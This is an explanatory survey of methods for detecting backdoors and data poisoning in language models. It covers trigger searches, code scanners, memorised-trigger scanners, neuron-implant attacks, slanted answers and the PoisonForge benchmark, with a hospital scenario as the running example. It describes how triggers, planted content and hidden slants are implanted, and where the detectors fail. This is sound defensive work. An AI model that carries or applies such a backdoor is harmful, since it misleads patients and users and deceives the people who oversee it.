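ToxScreen assumes that the defender can read the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about. The defender does not have the training data, a clean version of the model or the trigger, and does not know for sure that the model is poisoned. A hospital has roughly this much access to a model downloaded from an unknown publisher, but less to a rented one.

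In the simplest search, which was also the most successful, the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real search would be harder than the one Hughes and colleagues ran, because they added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. Their result shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but a real tester would first have to include it in the list. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers. Those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the same method can't cover even two-token phrases.

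The search also produces false hits. Many models have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a jailbreak, text that gets round a model's safety training, can look like a trigger. On one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking was meaningless. In two other cases, ordinary tokens ranked above the trigger, which came 23rd in one and 345th in the other. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. That is a sensible reason to reject a model but weak evidence of poisoning, because careless training could have the same effect.

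More sophisticated searches did worse. Gradient-based methods use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt would make the unwanted behaviour more likely. The researchers tried three of these methods, which found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They calculated a number, σ₁, for how strongly small changes in the input alter the influence of the parameters on a behaviour such as refusal. On a harmful request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal, and σ₁ drops. For a candidate c, they compared the two values:

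ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

The filter kept only candidates that caused the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the false hits and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives the ρ limit as 0.70, so anyone using the method should choose a limit by testing it on models whose triggers they know.

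Triggers based on meaning were easier to set off but harder to identify exactly. A backdoor trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. In entity steering, the trigger is any discussion of the chosen person, so there is no special word to find. A tester can ask about a long list of people, but the list has to include the person the attacker picked, and the tester has to recognise the slant in the answers.

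No method found every backdoor, and removing parts of the model was not a reliable remedy. Cutting half of the attention heads, components that relate tokens to one another, reduced the success rate of refusal attacks from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Removing 90% of a model's components or parameters did not weaken sentiment attacks. The share of negative answers rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though the models could then do no better than guess on the knowledge test.

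### An odd change in truthfulness scores

The poisoning did change scores on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Sentiment and entity steering raised scores by up to 10% compared with clean models, while refusal suppression lowered them. Scores on three other benchmarks, which cover science and common sense, stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' scores.

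Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a warning. But they measured the shift against matched clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. With only the poisoned model's score, the defender couldn't tell whether it was ten points too high. Comparing it with the score before fine-tuning wouldn't be enough, because clean fine-tuning can also change the score.

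The signal is more useful to a hospital that fine-tunes its own model and can train a control on examples that pharmacists have read. Even then, the staff should look for a change in the score in either direction, because two of the four attacks raised it, which would normally look like an improvement.

### Scanning code for recurring flaws

Testers can also search for the planted output instead of the trigger. This suits models that write software, where the harm is often a known type of security flaw. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead to an attacker's code running.

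CodeScan, a tool that Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, needs only the model's output. It builds on an earlier scanner, BAIT, which relies on a side effect of poisoning. If a tester supplies the first token of the planted text, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan works as follows:

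1. The tester names a type of flaw, such as one that lets attackers run scripts in a visitor's browser, and supplies harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. The software adds a candidate token to the end of each program and asks the model to continue. It repeats this for the other tokens in a vocabulary, which can come from a different model.
3. It converts the continuations into syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, so that differences in file and variable names no longer matter. It then looks for structures that recur across the different programs.
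4. A language model examines the recurring structures for the named flaw. If it finds one, the scanner flags the model as poisoned.

The third step corrects a weakness of BAIT, which looks for matching tokens. BAIT can miss code that does the same thing with different names, and it can flag harmless code that is the same everywhere, such as a list of the months. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. They tested CodeScan on 117 models, with four attacks and three types of flaw, and report an accuracy above 97% and an average F1 of about 0.98.

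CodeScan can't detect a flaw that the tester hasn't named. This limitation is less serious because attackers have good reason to choose well-known flaws that work reliably. Many of the test models were poisoned, so precision would be lower where poisoning is rare. CodeScan might also flag a clean model that had learned the same flaw from careless programmers' code, though the developer would want to know about that anyway.

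The method doesn't transfer easily to medical advice. A sound assistant should consistently tell patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, so consistent answers alone aren't suspicious. The hospital could start an answer with "Ibuprofen is" and compare the continuations with its interaction table, but nobody has shown that this would reveal a medical backdoor. Some chat services also prevent users from writing the beginning of an answer.

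### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

A model sometimes memorises parts of its training data, and those parts may include the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for memorised triggers by prompting the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. These prompts can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effects on the model.

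Two internal effects help with the ranking. Attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token, tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the model switches from many possible answers to the one the attacker planted.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, since part of it often works. For some models, a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This makes a tester more likely to set off the backdoor by chance. If only the exact trigger works and it occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts, 10,000 random prompts have a 9.5% chance of including it. If variants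 also work and raise the rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance of including at least one is 63%.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the planted response is always the same, and can miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. The model produced 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the backdoor. When the trigger is an attitude, there may be no fixed string for the model to memorise.

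The hospital can run a cheaper search itself by guessing what an attacker might target. The staff could take 30 dangerous questions and write 100 versions of each, every one with a different detail, such as the name of a clinic or manufacturer, a future date, a job title or a change of language. The correct advice for all 3,000 prompts is already in the interaction table. If the assistant advises against ibuprofen in 99 versions of a question but recommends it in the one that names a certain clinic, that name is a suspected trigger, and the staff can try it in other questions. The search covers only triggers that somebody thought of, but it is far more likely to find those than a random sample is.

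### Inspecting the parameters

Someone who has the model's files can look for changes in its parameters. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a form of model poisoning rather than data poisoning. The attack alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons, which are small units inside the model. The altered agent passes standard safety tests but runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears.

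Implanting neurons in a model leaves a recognisable pattern of large parameter changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI agents can identify these edits. But reliable detection requires comparing the model's parameters with the originals. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, who warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

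Data poisoning is harder to find this way because the changes from poisoned fine-tuning may be spread as widely as those from clean training. Comparing a model with the original also misses poison in the pretraining data, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, because the original contains the backdoor too. The same limit applies to the checksums and signed model files that *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends at each stage of development.

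It is easier to use a model's internal activity to confirm a suspected trigger than to find an unknown one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, as did those who tested the drift detector described earlier. A hospital that suspects a particular trigger could use such features to check whether that trigger has an unusual effect inside the model.

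### Checking answers and actions in use

Testers have to guess the trigger to find it before deployment, but they can check the assistant's everyday output without guessing. If the assistant receives a million prompts and 1 in 100,000 contains the trigger, checking every answer would include the answers to the roughly ten prompts that contain it.

This works best for agents, because a simple rule can often recognise a dangerous action. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the agent had to issue a command that downloaded and ran a program, whatever the trigger. Software can block such commands or ask a person to approve them. The researchers consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, restricting their access to outside networks, and running the code they write in an isolated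 environment.

The hospital could use its interaction table in the same way for written advice, holding back any answer that recommends a listed combination until a pharmacist has read it. This narrow rule would avoid most of the false alarms that a general fact-checker produces. It would catch the advice about ibuprofen the first time a patient's question named the clinic, as long as the software recognised the recommendation, but it would miss a backdoor that gave bad advice on a subject outside the table.

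## Slanted answers that contain no false statement

The hospital's rule against listed drug combinations works because the wrong answers it targets are identifiable. A slanted answer can mislead a patient using only true sentences, through its choice of facts, their order and tone, and the product it recommends. To find a slant, the staff usually have to compare many answers, and they need some idea of what an attacker might want to promote or discredit.

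### An accurate summary that misleads

Suppose the trusted reference contains ten facts about two hypothetical painkillers, A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose pain it relieves | 60% | 60% |
| Patients who get nausea | 5% | 5% |
| Serious liver damage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Doses per day | One | Two |
| Cost per month | $30 | $10 |

A balanced summary might read: "Drugs A and B each relieve pain in 60% of patients. Both cause nausea in 5% and serious liver damage in 1 in 10,000. A needs one dose a day and costs $30 a month, while B needs two and costs $10."

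A slanted answer might read: "A relieves pain in 60% of patients and needs only one dose a day. With B, patients have to remember two doses. B causes nausea in 5% of them and serious liver damage in 1 in 10,000."

The reference supports all five factual claims in the slanted summary, so checking those claims would not reveal the slant. Comparing embeddings would probably miss it too, since both summaries share most of their subject matter and vocabulary with the reference. An entailment classifier run in both directions could detect that the slanted summary leaves out five facts, but every short answer leaves something out. All five omissions here favour A, as do the words "only" and "have to remember", which add no claim that could be checked.

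*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a logically sound claim can still mislead if readers infer more than it supports, and treats this as a real limit of such methods. Splitting an answer into separate claims may preserve their truth but lose what they imply together. Even the order of two clauses can matter. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims, which leaves a different impression if its two halves are swapped.

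Asking a language model whether an answer is misleading isn't enough. In *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, models could often tell how readers would interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when it did so by leaving things out.

### Comparing answers to matched questions

One way to expose a slant is to ask the same question about two similar people, firms or countries and compare the answers. The staff could write a short trial report, put a different manufacturer's name in each copy, and ask the assistant to summarise each one for patients. The copies differ only in the name, so any consistent difference in tone must come from it. Software should replace the names in the summaries with a neutral label before a judge scores them, so that the judge's preferences don't affect the result.

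Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu used this approach on a very large scale. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task and swapped in the names of politicians, countries or companies. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label. For example, if X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, X is not credible, whoever X is. The bias score for one name in one sentence was

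δ = (s − μ) / σ,

where s measures how favourable the model's judgement was, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all the names tried in that sentence. Averaging δ over many sentences shows whether a name consistently gets better or worse treatment.

A judge can also read the two answers side by side. Phan and colleagues gave models the same requests, some for favourable answers and some for critical ones, about opposing political subjects such as Obama and Reagan. A language-model judge looked for 38 ways of slanting an answer, including adding caveats to only one side. They note that each technique may be defensible on its own, so the bias shows only across many answers. They also scored helpfulness separately, because a model that hedged about everyone would appear perfectly even-handed.

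Matched questions work only if the pairs are comparable and at least one pair includes the attacker's target. A test of ten drug companies would miss a slant against an eleventh. The same problem limits the search for backdoors that make a model speak badly of one person. Supplying the facts can also hide a slant that depends on omission, because a model may repeat supplied facts that it would leave out when answering from memory. The staff should therefore also ask about the products without supplying a report.

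### Counting recommendations

A single recommendation for A may be reasonable even if B is just as good. But if the assistant recommends A in 95 of 100 suitable cases, that preference needs an explanation.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) describes a way to count recommendations in ordinary answers. The researchers wrote 2,070 questions on ten topics, such as laptops and hotels, for nine kinds of user, including people on a budget and people who care most about quality. They asked each question in a new conversation. GPT-4o read each answer five times, listing the answer's top five recommendations each time, and a majority vote settled differences between the lists. The researchers then counted how often each brand appeared.

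The hospital could ask 200 varied questions in which A and B are equally suitable. Suppose the assistant recommended A in 100 answers before an update and in 130 afterwards. If the answers are independent, a shift this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. That is strong evidence of a change if the staff had decided beforehand to watch A. If they were watching 40 pairs of products, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.125%, and the same shift would not be statistically significant. A short list of likely targets makes the test more sensitive and requires fewer questions.

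The staff can build this list by asking who would gain from slanted answers. It might include expensive drugs with cheaper equivalents, products facing new competition, and companies involved in lawsuits. They should also record any name that first appears after an update. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model advertise an invented company called Gibble. Sudden recommendations for an unknown company are much easier to notice than a small increase for a popular one.

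Testers must keep the wording of the questions the same between rounds. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested 102 models on 42 types of product. The most common answer was Nike when the models were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for the model's own pick, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. A tester who changed "name" to "recommend" between rounds could mistake this difference for an attack.

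### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Fact-checkers usually measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Finding omissions requires factual recall, the share of relevant reference facts that the answer includes. The slanted summary has a precision of 100% and a factual recall of 50%.

Software can measure recall by turning the reference into questions and checking whether the model's answer contains enough information to answer them. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes such a method, and gives one-sided answers to conflicting evidence as an example of what these metrics should detect. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights each fact by importance, so that omitting liver damage could lower the score more than omitting the price. It found that current models do much better on precision than on recall,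 so low recall is normal and is only weak evidence of poisoning.

Overall recall can also rank a slanted answer above a fair one. A short answer saying only that both drugs relieve pain in 60% of patients and cause nausea in 5% includes four of the ten facts, for a recall of 40%. It is less complete than the slanted summary, but treats the two products equally. The staff should therefore count favourable and unfavourable facts separately for each product. For the slanted summary, the counts are:

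| | Favourable facts included | Unfavourable facts included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| B | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

One slanted answer could be an accident, but the same slant in most of 100 answers would be hard to explain by chance.

This method needs a complete reference and agreement about which facts favour which side. That is fairly easy for price and side effects, but harder for news. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether each of 594 facts reported in only one side's article could sway readers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Lai and colleagues also found that four methods for reducing bias worked largely by making answers shorter. A tester who counted only the slanted facts would record an improvement, even though the answers had also lost useful information.

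### Separating a planted slant from ordinary bias

All of these checks will find slants in models that nobody has poisoned, because models learn from web pages, which do not cover companies, countries or politicians equally. In the study by Elbouanani and colleagues, Google had an average bias score of +0.82, while PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, had −0.59. Drug companies were among the groups that scored below average. The researchers warn that some of these differences may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness, and that small changes in wording can alter the scores. They tested only classification, so the results may not apply to longer answers.

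The frontier models that Phan and colleagues tested also framed political topics unevenly, scoring only 25% to 47% on a scale where higher scores mean more even treatment. A hospital that treated every uneven pair of answers as evidence of poisoning would have to reject all of these models.

Popular brands also dominate recommendations. Rienecker and colleagues tested versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in March 2025. Averaged over the ten topics, each model's most frequent recommendation appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers. American brands dominated the running shoe recommendations, although only four of the world's ten best-selling brands were American. Sales are an imperfect standard, since the best-selling shoe may not be the best for a particular runner.

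A baseline from before an update removes existing bias, but a new preference can still have an innocent cause. Parikh examined three open models at successive stages of training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers added 11 to 24 percentage points to the probability of the brands that most models pick. Yet in one model's 260,000 training pairs, the better answer named such a brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the preferences came from the models that judged which answers were better, but does not know exactly how. The hospital could see a large shift towards one product after an update even if no training example mentioned that product.

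Testers can also ask a model directly about its preferences and loyalties. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), direct questioning flagged 100% of standard poisoned cases but also 30% of clean controls. When the preference depended on a trigger, it flagged 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of cases for the four models tested, compared with 10% of controls.

### PoisonForge: planting content in one kind of task

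In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how easily poisoned fine-tuning data can affect one kind of task without affecting others. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples from one other task. The target tasks were writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, and a longer story from a short summary. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It could be one fixed item, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America.

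On poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and settings. In each model's most vulnerable setting, it exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for one. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Longer outputs were harder to poison. With one fixed item, the average success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words.

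Poisoning hardly changed the results of standard tests. Scores on three general benchmarks differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point, and the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to 50 unrelated tasks. Searching the models' answers for the exact content of the poisoned examples would not always work either. When the category was years, the ten examples contained seven different years, but the poisoned models produced an average of 39, most of them not in the examples.

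The average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but 4.7% when the researchers updated all the parameters. Full training can still be vulnerable, since later experiments with a higher learning rate produced successful attacks.

The benchmark uses planted content as a substitute for slant. Software can find an out-of-place word such as "Guatemala" in a poem, but a slanted comparison of A and B might use only words that a fair comparison would also use. The benchmark therefore shows that an attacker can confine a change to one task, but not how well a model would learn a subtle preference.

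### Localize-and-Detect: finding the affected task

Sun and colleagues built Localize-and-Detect, described earlier, to find this kind of attack. The tester needs to query both the fine-tuned model and the original, and needs a list of tasks that includes the attacker's target. The tester doesn't need access to the parameters or training data, but does need next-token probabilities, though only for the five most likely tokens at each position.

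Its first stage picks the three tasks that fine-tuning changed most, and its second looks for new wording that recurs in the answers. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token and m is their average, the first stage measures the change as

D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where KL(p, m) adds up p × ln(p/m) over the possible tokens. Suppose the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. Then D is about 0.10. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and 0.69 if the models had no likely token in common.

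The method named the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, compared with 56 for Llama. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which often used the ordinary phrase "make sure" in its summaries. In another group of 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on the run. Searching all 141 tasks instead of three would have flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, so the first stage is essential.

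The list of tasks is the most serious weakness. When the researchers removed the target task from it, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Several other conditions also reduced detection:

- With reworded instructions, the method named the right task for 34 models, compared with 55 in the same run with the original wording. Part of the drop occurred because rewording also weakened the attacks.
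- With ordinary training data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, it named the right task for at most two of 12 models, compared with eight before. Checking the ten highest-ranked tasks instead of three restored the figure to eight, at about three times the cost of generating answers.
- If the planted content appeared under several different names, no single name might recur often enough to raise an alarm.

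Access to the models' internal activity helped only when the tester also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. A scanner that looks for memorised triggers flagged none of the 18 poisoned models it examined, because this attack has no trigger phrase.

These experiments also show that spillover can be high, although it was low in PoisonForge. In 23 of the 108 Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to some other task. The models had up to 50 poisoned examples, compared with ten in PoisonForge, and an average over many tasks can hide one that is badly affected. A tester who doesn't check the targeted task may still find the planted content in answers to other tasks.

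The method would probably fail at its second stage on the painkiller comparison. The original model would mention both A and B, so the software would discard their names as normal wording, just as it discarded "Birds" in the poems. It would be more useful to compare how often the model recommends each drug, or which facts it omits, before and after fine-tuning.

### Whether a neutral reference exists

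The hospital can agree on a fair comparison of two painkillers with good trials, but people who accept the same facts about a contested political question may still disagree about which ones belong in a short answer. A source labelled "centre" does not resolve that disagreement, because Lai and colleagues use the label for a position relative to other outlets, and their centre articles also contained facts that annotators considered slanted.

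One alternative is to require consistency instead of neutrality. With matched questions about Obama and Reagan, evaluators don't need a reference answer for either; they only check whether the model treats both similarly. But this assumes that the two subjects deserve similar treatment. If B caused liver damage ten times as often as A, giving their risks equal emphasis would mislead patients.

Investigators can also compare the assistant with a panel of other models. If nine models recommend A about half the time and the assistant recommends it 95% of the time, its preference is unusual and worth investigating. This comparison can expose a slant planted in one company's training data without anyone having to define the ideal answer.

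Models share many preferences. Parikh found that they tend to move together towards recommending the same brands. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended towards the political centre when both rating and summarising articles. If an attacker's web pages had influenced every model in a panel of reference models, the slant would look normal. A panel can also make an ordinary preference look suspicious. For example, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations for an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

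The errors of different models do not reliably cancel out either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles to summarise. Small Qwen2.5 models leaned left and Llama 3 models leaned right, so a panel's average slant would depend on how many of each it included.

A panel of sources has the advantage that readers can inspect it. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used cosine similarity to compare supposedly neutral summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning reports of the same events. This shows which side a summary resembles more, although embeddings may miss a small change in emphasis. Someone also has to choose the sources, and a panel with equal numbers from each side can give a weak position more support than the evidence justifies.

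A fact that only one side reports is not necessarily slanted. In the collection by Lai and colleagues, about 24,400 facts appeared on only one side, and software trained to imitate the annotators labelled about 5,200 of them as slanted. Flagging every one-sided fact would produce nearly four false alarms for each slanted fact, even if all the labels were right.

The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down its standard of fairness before testing. For any two drugs, it might require the assistant to cover effectiveness, common side effects, serious risks and cost for both. Pharmacists can argue about that list openly, and software can check answers against it. On a contested political question, choosing what to list requires a judgement about what matters, so the testers should publish the list with their results.
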